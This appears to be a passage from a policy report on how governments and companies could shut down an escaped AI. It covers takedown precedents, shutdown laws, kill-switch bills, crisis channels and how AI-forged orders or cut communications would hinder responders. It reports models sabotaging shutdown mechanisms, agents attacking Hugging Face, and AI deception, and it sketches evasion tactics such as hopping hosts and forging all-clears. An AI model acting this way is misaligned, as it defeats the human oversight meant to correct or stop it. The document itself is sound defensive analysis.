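The AI might also react faster than a criminal gang. Conficker's author released a new version four days after the group announced itself, and TrickBot's operators set up replacement servers within days. But each copy of an AI could start moving as soon as it detected a closure nearby. Laboratory evidence also suggests that some models will interfere with a shutdown. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark of more realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time.

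These experiments tested how single agents dealt with their own off switches. They do not show that thousands of copies could organize a response to an international takedown. But copies could hamper a takedown without much organization, since each could move to a new host when its old one looked unsafe. If copies can do this, defenders have more reason to follow the model of the Emotet operation, with its long preparation and single coordinated action, than that of the TrickBot one.

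The Emotet operation also relied on an update system through which police could send every machine the same command. An AI whose copies work independently may have no shared channel like this to take over. Even a shutdown command that works may miss some machines. Mozi, a botnet of home routers and similar devices, lost most of its machines in 2023 after somebody sent them a command to stop, but a significant fraction of the botnet was still active nearly two years later.

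Defenders might instead be able to persuade individual copies to shut down. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files when told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. Relying on this would be unwise with an AI skilled enough to spread around the world.

Police also have less leverage over an AI than over criminals. A gang wants to make money and stay out of prison, so it may give up when a network becomes unprofitable or attracts too much attention. An AI that was trying to survive would not have the same reasons to stop. Arresting anyone helping it could still matter, especially if they supplied it with machines or money.

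Despite these differences, much of what the Conficker group learned about organizing people would still apply. The group worked quickly at first because its core members already knew one another. As it expanded, it had to deal with people nobody had vetted, and its mailing list reached at least 300 addresses by late March. Some members worried that the worm's author was reading the list. Defenders against a rogue AI in case B could face the same problem, since they would have to share lists of suspected hosts with many companies, and the AI might be inside one of those companies.

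Advance arrangements would help with this. After Conficker, ICANN created a procedure for registries to quickly get permission to depart from their contracts during a security emergency, and it began work on keeping a security contact for each country's registry. Cloud companies and data centers could agree on similar contacts and permissions before an AI escapes. If they also agreed on how to check who is calling, it would be harder for an AI to delay the response by imitating an official request.

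Responders would also need to plan for a long effort. When The Rendon Group asked coalition members what they would tell themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer fight. Within months, registries were asking how long they had to keep blocking domain names, and some eventually stopped blocking those of the later version. They were tiring of a measure that took staff time but didn't interrupt their ordinary business. A cloud company that had to keep whole sites closed while investigators searched for the last copies would lose revenue every day, and would probably ask the same question much sooner.

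## Who may order a shutdown, and what must governments agree on?

Governments can already order many companies to switch things off, but mostly under laws written for power shortages, wars and computer crime. No law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to let one authority halt an AI wherever it runs. When some of the computers running the AI are abroad, a government needs help from the countries they are in, or from a company that can control its own sites there.

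### Choice, request and order

An actor may switch off a machine because it chooses to, because a government asks, or because a government orders it to.

A shutdown is usually quickest when a company chooses to carry it out itself. In August 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. Cloud companies also seldom need a government's permission to act, because their contracts generally let them suspend a customer who breaks the rules. But choosing to shut down an AI only helps if the organization has the means to do it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, which found that 79 percent of organizations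 had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

A government needs no legal power to make a request, so it can ask anyone, including a foreign company. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and the company complied under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with the leading developers. A small hosting company that has never dealt with the government might be slower to agree or mistake the request for a hoax.

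An order can compel a company that refuses to act, and it gives a willing company a better defense against customers' claims than an informal request would. But officials need a law that fits the situation, and they must name a recipient who can carry out the order. The US government used export controls when it wanted Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026.

### What governments can order today

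| Recipient | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No general power to halt a model | The European Commission can require a model's withdrawal from the market | No AI statute; emergency regulations | Regulators can suspend a public AI service |
| Cloud company | Court orders | Binding instructions about security incidents | Emergency regulations | Instructions to deal with security incidents |
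| Utility or grid operator | Orders in a declared grid security emergency | Disconnection under grid defense plans | Rationing orders; emergency regulations | Rationing by provincial governments |
| Network operator | Closure by the president in wartime and some other emergencies | Mostly national laws | Suspension for public safety or national security | Regional restrictions approved by the central government |

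The European Union has the most detailed AI law of the four. Its AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar control, and organizations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button. The Commission's power concerns a model's availability on the market, where copies running on stolen accounts were never offered.

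A European cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, may be more useful in case B, where the AI has rented or broken into machines at several cloud companies. The law covers cloud and data center companies, and lets national authorities give the most important of them binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident. A copy of the AI that was breaking into other systems would probably count as an incident, but one that paid for its machines and harmed nobody might not.

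China's rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service when its provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. Rules in force since July 2026 also require companies offering human-like chatbots to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat. Perez describes these laws as designed to control information. They apply to services offered to the public, so they fit case A much better than an AI running in secret. China's Cybersecurity Law is broader because it lets the authorities require network operators, a broad category that includes online service providers, to take technical measures against a security incident.

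Governments' powers over electricity are mostly for keeping the grid working. In the United States, once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order emergency measures to protect the grid. The definition of such an emergency includes malicious electronic acts, so an AI that hacked power stations might qualify, but one that only used electricity would not. Texas Senate Bill 6 has the same limitation. European grid operators can disconnect customers to prevent a collapse, and Britain's Energy Act 1976 lets ministers restrict electricity use when supplies are in danger. In China, the government of Sichuan province ordered factories in most of its cities to stop for several days in August 2022 so that households could keep their power.

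Powers over communications can be broader. Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister order the suspension of a provider's right to run a network to protect public safety or national security. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions in a particular region with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Before that law existed, the authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months, starting in 2009. An American president can close radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming war or a threat of war. Internet cables presumably count as wire, so using this power against an AI would require a proclamation that could itself alarm other countries.

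Britain has no AI statute, but its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is perhaps the most flexible law of the group. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, and existing laws might not be enough, the government can make temporary regulations covering almost anything. It could presumably use them to order cloud companies, landlords and utilities to act together. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days.

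No government is known to have used any of these electricity or communications powers against an AI. Most of the powers are also blunt. They may let a minister close a network or ration a city's electricity, but the minister still wouldn't know which building the AI is in.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI?

Perez tried to measure this using 1,400 incidents from 2003 to May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident under fixed rules. A procedure set in advance settled their disagreements, and Perez decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

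Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 ended as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
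| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The 80 percent figure is easy to misread. A 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck counts as a case with no stop, because it was over before anyone could intervene. A case in which a company withdraws a product after the harm is complete also counts as having no stop. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many cases in which somebody switched a system off in time.

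Perez also found that in 632 of the 972 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. This is the study's main evidence that stopping AI is usually a legal problem, but it depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though reliable technical screening for them does not exist. The two models' labels for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 percent of incidents, compared with 80 percent for what had actually stopped the system.

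The results for autonomous systems are more relevant to a rogue AI, and they support the opposite conclusion. In 30 of the 35 incidents involving these systems where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was technical. This evidence is still thin, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The whole collection has two cases of a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In the other, the Grok chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

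### Forty sets of rules

Perez then examined forty sets of AI rules, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI or be able to stop one. They are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labeling AI content, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation, and the other four apply to a service or its use.

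Vietnam's law divides responsibilities most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency can also require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no rule specifies which agency should act. None of the forty fully covers how several organizations should coordinate a shutdown, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

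The EU's AI Act comes closest to a chain of communication. An organization that suspends a dangerous system has to notify the system's provider and the authorities, and a provider that takes corrective action has to notify its distributors and users. But the Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped everywhere. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days. In fifteen days, a single copy of an AI that doubled in number every day could become more than 30,000 copies.

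Perez also found that none of the rules in force covers the servers an AI runs on, the chips inside them or their power supply. But Perez surveyed only rules whose main purpose is to govern AI, which leaves out the electricity and communications laws described above. Those laws still give governments some control in this area. The missing laws are ones that would connect those powers to an AI emergency and name the people who should use them.

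To fill this gap, Perez proposes an emergency power to order compute providers and similar companies to interrupt specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed, and affected companies could get a prompt review. A shared plan would also have to bind every company whose help a shutdown might need before an AI went into use. The plan seems well suited to case A, where contracts already identify those companies. In case B, the emergency power would matter more because the AI would choose its own hosts, some of which would never have seen the plan.

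### The American proposals

Members of Congress introduced several bills after the Hugging Face incident. The most far-reaching is the AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

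The sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, ten or more deaths, and an AI gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

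The trigger about weights could be valuable because it might let the government act before an AI had spread. The order would still go to the company concerned. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the department would get no direct access to developers' servers.

The bill could reach an agent whose harness runs outside the developer's systems but sends its requests to the developer's model, since the developer could suspend the account. A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model might also be covered if it earned enough from those sales. But the bill would probably not cover a cloud company whose customer was secretly running a stolen copy, or the owner of an infected home computer, because neither would be offering the model to anyone. An order to the developer would not stop those copies.

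The bill may also fail to cover incidents that begin in testing. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast lists this as an open question. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, but a company could reply that the test was still running.

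A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with just enough revenue to be covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine would easily outweigh the benefit of staying open. A company earning $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights. This is sensible for investigators, but it means an order would be meant to contain the AI first and leave eradicating it for later.

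Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such a law would help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the law immediately against various kinds of cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong for cases B and C, where somebody has to find the hosts before an order can take effect. It is weaker for case A, where the developer knows where its copies are and the main obstacle may be that it doesn't want to shut them down.

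The AI Emergency Button Act is narrower. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and put the company in charge of using it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it without a full debate. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. As Kennedy described it, the bill would ensure that developers could stop the copies they controlled, but it would not help stop copies that had left their control.

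California has so far only ordered a study. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order creating an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide, and The Indian Express (2026) reports that the panel must consider a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that went further than the federal proposals in one respect. Perez notes that it would have required some operators of large computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to carry out a shutdown. That requirement might have made it possible to shut down a copy running on a rented machine.

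The proposals may do better next year, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government. President Trump has so far preferred that companies police themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord he signed with AI executives in September as voluntary, and Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI.

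### When can one country act alone?

One country can act alone if its laws reach enough actors to stop every copy. In June 2026, an American order to Anthropic, an American company, ended access to two models for users worldwide.

Ordering a shutdown is harder when the machines are abroad. An American cloud company can probably stop a machine in Dublin from an office in Seattle, and an American court or official might order it to. Congress took this approach to data in 2018, when it required American providers to hand over records under a valid order even if they stored them abroad. But Irish law also applies to the Dublin site, whose customers may include Irish hospitals. Courts in different countries have clashed over smaller matters. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide, and a few months later an American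 court blocked the order's enforcement in the United States.

A government needs other countries' help when a copy of the AI is on machines that its own companies don't control. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points that answer urgent requests day and night. But the treaty is mainly for preserving and sharing evidence, and China and Russia have not joined. Formal requests for legal help between countries often take months. If the number of copies doubled every week, there would be 16 times as many after only four weeks.

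If the other government refuses, or denies that the AI is there, the remaining options are to hack the site or attack it physically. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Some governments claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, but others reject it. Nobody has tested whether this claimed right would cover an AI with no government behind it. A state might also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. Most lawyers doubt that necessity could excuse an armed attack.

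Whether or not a foreign shutdown was legal, the targeted country would see its data centers lose power or its servers fail without knowing why. A hostile military might begin a war this way. The government might not know that a rogue AI was using those machines, and might not believe a rival who said so afterwards.

A country could alarm other countries even by acting only at home. If it suddenly cut its international cables or closed its satellite links, its rivals might think it was preparing to attack. Announcing the shutdown first would help only if the announcement reached the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

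### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues suggests that a government might struggle to choose a response until it knew who was attacking. Each of the four sessions had a new group of players, normally 10 to 16 people, and was planned to last two hours.

In the first of two turns, a massive cyberattack hit the United States and nobody could say who was behind it. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, with no known motive.

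The players' preferred responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually incompatible. For example, a government that blames China might want to retaliate and keep its evidence secret, while one that blames a rogue AI might need China to search its own data centers and would have to share evidence to persuade it. If officials retaliated against China and learned a week later that a rogue AI was responsible, they might have lost China's cooperation.

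Finding the real attacker could take longer than a week. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face reported it, but OpenAI had the agents' messages on its own systems. Investigators without such records might need much longer. The players also recognized that, without information from the owners of the affected networks, a government could see little of what an AI was doing. Many noted that most people able to analyze the AI worked for private companies.

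Real officials might behave differently from the players, who all took American roles, needed no preparation, and learned who was guilty when the designers chose to tell them. RAND plans to draw conclusions about the best policies only after many more runs. The finding about incompatible responses still seems fairly robust, because it doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is and requires only an attack that several parties could plausibly have carried out.

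### What crisis channels would have to carry

A direct line between governments could shorten the period of confusion. The reported US-China hotline on AI safety would be the most important, because those two countries hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, has also proposed crisis channels.

Older agreements suggest what such a channel needs. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorized act that might set off a nuclear weapon. On the same day they agreed to improve their 1963 hotline. The promise mattered because it committed each side to admit that it had lost control of something dangerous. A government whose leading AI company had let a model escape would have commercial and military reasons to keep quiet, so a similar promise about AI would be worth having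 before any model escapes.

The two governments would also have to agree on what evidence to exchange. A list of suspicious network addresses might reveal how the sender had obtained them. A digital fingerprint of the AI's weights would reveal less, and the other country could search for matching files in its own data centers. The search would fail if the AI had altered or compressed its weights, since even a small change produces a different fingerprint.

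Trust would be the harder problem, because either government might suspect the other of inventing a rogue AI to get a competitor's data center closed. Letting each country shut down its own sites would reduce this suspicion and avoid the dangers of a strike, but the other side would want proof that the machines were off. The two governments would need to agree on who could inspect the machines and who could decide that it was safe to switch them on again.

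None of this helps if the other government won't answer the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the US defense secretary asked to speak to China's defense minister. China declined the call, although the line was working.

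## How far would cutting communications hinder the human response?

Cutting communications would most hinder finding the AI's hosts and confirming that they had stopped, because both tasks depend on comparing information that different organizations hold. It would least hinder someone who was already at the machine and had an order to shut it down. In several large communication failures since 2015, people on site could usually still act, but finding out what was wrong took longer, and work normally done remotely required a trip to the site.

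### What each step would lose

The table covers a scenario in which phones and internet links have failed across a wide area. The last column is a judgment, since nobody has tried to shut down an AI under these conditions.

| Step | What people lose | What they can still do | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Alerts from distant sites and reports from outsiders | Watch their own machines | Moderate |
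| Locate | Other organizations' customer records and traffic logs | Search their own site | Very large |
| Decide | Advice and permission from managers, lawyers and officials | Use the authority they already have | Large if they need permission, otherwise small |
| Send the order | Phone, email and chat | Use a backup channel or send a courier | Large without preparation |
| Carry it out | Remote control of the machines | Open the breakers by hand | Small if trained staff are on site |
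| Verify | Reports from other sites, and scans for machines that still respond | Check one building | Very large for the AI as a whole |
| Keep it off | Warnings that the AI has reappeared elsewhere | Padlock the breakers | Small for one site, large for the rest |

Locating hosts suffers so much because an investigation goes in rounds. If a copy relays its attacks through five companies' machines, investigators need the first company's records before they know whom to ask next. At an hour per answer, they reach the source in five hours. If each question travels by car and takes a day, they need five days, and an AI that doubled every day would by then have 32 times as many copies. (It might not be able to double at that rate while the network was down.)

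Sharing evidence also gets harder as more companies take part. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to exchange only a few details to establish whose agents were involved, and one short call could cover those. But if 20 companies each had to share evidence with all the others, they would need 190 such calls. A central office could cut this to 20, if every company could reach it.

With communications cut, headquarters could not tell whether a site had shut down, refused the order or never received it. Until the network returned, responders would know the status of only the sites that someone had visited.

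### When repair crews depend on the broken network

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook ran a command to check the capacity of the network that links its data centers. The command disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug had kept a checking tool from blocking the command. The engineers' normal remote access failed, and so did their separate emergency network. Many of their diagnostic tools also stopped working because they relied on the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* quotes an insider who told NBC News that everyone was "just sort of standing around."

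Facebook sent engineers to the data centers, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

Most of the servers probably stayed on throughout the outage. Facebook reported that power use at individual data centers dipped by tens of megawatts, which suggests that the machines were mostly idle rather than without power. Engineers trying to stop a rogue AI on those servers would have faced the same locked doors as those repairing the network.

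Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had a longer failure on July 8, 2022. During an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter from some routers. The routers at the center of the network then received too much data and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which consultants wrote for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. Most Rogers employees used Rogers phones and internet connections, so they also lost contact with one another.

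| Time since the failure began | What Rogers had managed to do |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 17 minutes | The chief technology officer contacted counterparts at two rival carriers, Bell and TELUS |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reached the network operations center |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | The company notified the networks that handle 911 calls |
| Nearly 5 hours | It sent rival carriers' SIM cards to staff at remote sites |
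| 6 hours 36 minutes | It notified the regulator |
| About 14 hours | Engineers identified the cause |
| About 26 hours | Service was largely back |

One executive with a working phone could reach competitors fairly quickly. Diagnosis took much longer, partly because the error logs were on routers that nobody could reach remotely. It was also slow because Rogers had made several changes that night, and its technicians first concentrated on the wrong routers. Responders looking for an AI would likewise have several possibilities to check and evidence stored on machines they couldn't reach.

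Rogers's chief technology officer warned Bell and TELUS about possible cyberattacks, although Rogers had caused the outage itself. In the first hours of an outage, even the company responsible may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. An AI could exploit this by making its sabotage look like a botched upgrade.

### When someone attacks the channels on purpose

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine on December 23, 2015, also tried to obstruct the repair. They hacked into three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, which left about 225,000 customers without power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At two of the companies, operators watched the cursors on their control screens move by themselves.

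The attackers flooded one company's call center with calls for three hours. They had also scheduled the backup power for phone systems to switch off, and they overwrote the software in the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely. The call flood mainly kept customers from getting through, but Idaho National Laboratory judges that the attacks on the phones also seriously hampered the responders.

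The companies sent engineers to the substations, where they closed the breakers by hand and restored power within six hours. The physical part of an AI shutdown would be similar, except that engineers would open breakers to cut power. The engineers had a large advantage because each company knew where its substations were. In case B, with the AI on several companies' clouds, responders would not know where to go. SANS, an American cybersecurity training organization, cautioned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

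The workaround took the Ukrainian companies hours, but replacing what the attackers had destroyed took far longer. More than two months after the attack, the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, followed the same pattern. Early on February 24, 2022, at almost the same time as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the network that manages the company's KA-SAT internet service in Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, many of them within about 45 minutes.

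Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours, but the modems needed a remote update, a factory reset or replacement. By March 30 the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones. Its government customers kept their service because Viasat managed them directly, on a part of the network the attackers did not affect.

Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, lost remote control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts in a satellite cyber attack. Evwind reported at the time that the turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Almost four weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected just over half of them, and 618 wind farms were still offline, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. It took nearly eight weeks to pass 95 percent, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*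 (2022). Some wind farms switched to mobile phone links, but many had no backup.

Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on the stability of the country's electricity grid because the grid's operators had other ways to communicate, Power Technology reported.

Machines usually keep running when they lose contact with the people managing them, as the turbines did. That was welcome at a wind farm, but a server hosting a rogue AI would presumably keep running too, unless somebody had set it up to stop.

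### When the power fails too

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, calls it the continent's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. Phone networks failed gradually because mobile base stations have backup batteries. In Portugal the batteries last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and the most important stations also have generators.

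*From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) used signals from a large sample of phones to track the failure in Portugal. Normally fewer than one user in 1,000 has no service at all. Two hours into the blackout, more than one in ten had none, and by evening more than one in three. Home internet had failed immediately, so people turned to the mobile networks just as the operators were reducing capacity to save their batteries.

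The share of customers without service at the worst moment varied widely by operator, from just over 16 percent at MEO to nearly 30 percent at NOS, almost 70 percent at Vodafone and more than 90 percent at DIGI. Much of DIGI's network stayed down for over a day. A data center whose staff all had DIGI phones would have been almost completely cut off, but a single MEO phone would probably have kept it in contact. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Vodafone had restored 95 percent of its mobile traffic in Spain by the next morning.

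Restarting a national grid takes a lot of coordination. Operators have to add customers in small steps, because connecting too many at once can bring the system down again. Ortiz Noval's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* describes the restart at e-distribución, which distributes electricity to 10.6 million customers on the Spanish mainland. Red Eléctrica, which runs the national grid, told the distributors when to connect more customers, at first only 25 or 50 megawatts at a time. Nearly 90 control room technicians and about 750 people in the field carried out some 25,500 operations. Staff went in person to substations that had lost their remote links.

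After the Iberian blackout, Portugal's grid was fully back in 12 hours and Spain's in 16, according to The Portugal News (2026). Red Eléctrica (2025), describing its own performance, reported that it had stayed in constant contact with the government and coordinated with its counterparts in Europe. But the official investigation found that several distribution companies and large electricity users had trouble communicating during the restart, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

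The blackout is still the best evidence that hundreds of people can work together while public networks are failing. Those people had a rehearsed plan, a list of their own equipment and one organization whose instructions everybody expected to follow. Companies trying to shut down an AI across several clouds today would have none of these.

Public services fared worse. Portugal's communications regulator found that people could seldom reach the emergency number from fixed lines, although calls went through wherever at least one mobile network was still working. The failure also disrupted communication between emergency services, according to Lusa (2025). A year later, Euronews (2026) reported that a group in Portugal's parliament was still recommending an overhaul of the emergency radio network and an alert system that did not depend on commercial mobile networks.

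### Backup channels

Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted secure communications in reserve. Several kinds already exist.

| Channel | How it works | Who usually has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | Puts certain calls ahead of others on a busy network | Governments, emergency services, some infrastructure companies | Useless if the network is down |
| Satellite phone | Sends the call through a satellite, usually to a ground station | Militaries, emergency services, ships, some large companies | Needs a clear view of the sky; hackers may attack the ground equipment |
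| Shortwave radio | Bounces signals off the upper atmosphere, over thousands of miles | Militaries, some government agencies, amateurs | Slow, needs a skilled operator, and anyone can listen |
| Utility radio network | Links a utility's control room to its crews | Electricity, gas and water companies | Covers only the utility's own area and staff |
| Courier | A person carries the message | Anyone | Takes hours or days |

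In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs priority calling services and coordinates a network of shortwave stations owned by public agencies and companies. Businesses that run critical infrastructure can apply to use them, and a large cloud company would probably qualify, but it has to enroll before the emergency. Grid operators are better prepared than companies in most other industries, because North American reliability standards require their control centers to have a second way of talking to one another.

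There seems to be no public survey of data center operators' backup communications. Large operators normally run a separate network for managing their equipment, which helps engineers reach their own machines but may not help them reach another company's staff. The biggest cloud companies can easily afford satellite phones and probably have some. A small hosting company may have only its employees' mobile phones. Even Rogers, which sells phone service, had only a limited number of rival carriers' SIM cards when its network failed.

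Rogers has since given its crisis staff backup connections from other carriers and built a separate management network. The CRTC's consultants also recommend that telecom companies consider low-orbit satellites as a backup for remote sites. After the Iberian blackout, proposals in Portugal included dedicated emergency SIM cards and better backup power for base stations, according to Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*. Most of these measures are cheap, and a data center could copy them.

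A backup channel works only if both sides have it and are listening. A satellite phone is no help if it is locked in a drawer, and it won't receive calls inside a windowless concrete building. One solution is for someone at each site to take the phone outside for the first five minutes of every hour.

These channels are much better for sending orders than evidence. Anyone can read a shutdown order over a radio in a few seconds. Reading out 1,000 network addresses at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, and a listener would make mistakes. A courier may be better for evidence, since a memory card can hold months of logs.

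How useful couriers are depends on how fast the AI grows. If the AI doubled its number of copies every week, it would have about 2.5 percent more after a courier's six-hour drive, so the delay would hardly matter. If it doubled them every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, it would have about 110 times as many.

### Forged orders and false all-clears

An operator whose phone line goes dead knows that something is wrong, even if the cause is unclear, but may not suspect a convincing forged message from a manager. An AI could also combine the two methods by cutting most channels and forging messages on the one it left open. People would be inclined to trust that channel because they had nothing else.

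The Viasat attackers in effect forged instructions to the modems by sending ordinary management commands from inside the trusted part of the network, and the modems carried them out. An employee who acts on any instruction in the company's chat system is almost as easy to misdirect as those modems were.

No AI is known to have forged an emergency order, but AI systems have shown some of the behavior that forging one would require. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists deception and manipulation among seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI, and cites evidence that AI systems can fabricate data to deceive their operators.

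An AI might forge an order to shut down a healthy site or an all-clear to restart an infected one, and staff need different levels of proof for each. Suppose a shutdown costs a site $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm if the order is genuine. Staff should then obey if they think the order is more than 20 percent likely to be genuine. Once the site is off, suppose each further day of closure costs $1 million and restarting too early would cause $50 million of harm. If staff could confirm an all-clear by waiting a day, they should wait unless they were already more than 98 percent sure of it.

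When weak proof is enough to shut down a site, even mediocre forgeries could close healthy ones. Shutting down a site that carries the defenders' phone calls should therefore require stronger proof.

**Codes agreed in advance** are the simplest protection. Headquarters and the site keep matching lists on paper, and each code works only once. If the codes are six random digits, a forger has a one-in-a-million chance with each guess. Having separate codes for shutting down and restarting prevents an AI that intercepts a shutdown code from using it to issue a false all-clear. The system fails if somebody photographs the list with a phone that the AI has hacked.

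Computers can do something similar with digital signatures, as Conficker's author did to stop others from sending commands to the worm. Signatures are very hard to forge, but an AI might steal the key that produces them or tamper with the computer that checks them.

**Calling back** means hanging up and dialing a number from a printed directory. This defeats a caller who has faked a phone number, but not an AI that controls the phone network and can redirect the call to itself. It is also impossible when the lines are down.

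Meeting in person is the strongest check on who somebody is, but not always on where an order came from. A courier may honestly deliver an order that a forger sent to the courier's boss, so at least one person in the chain must have checked the original.

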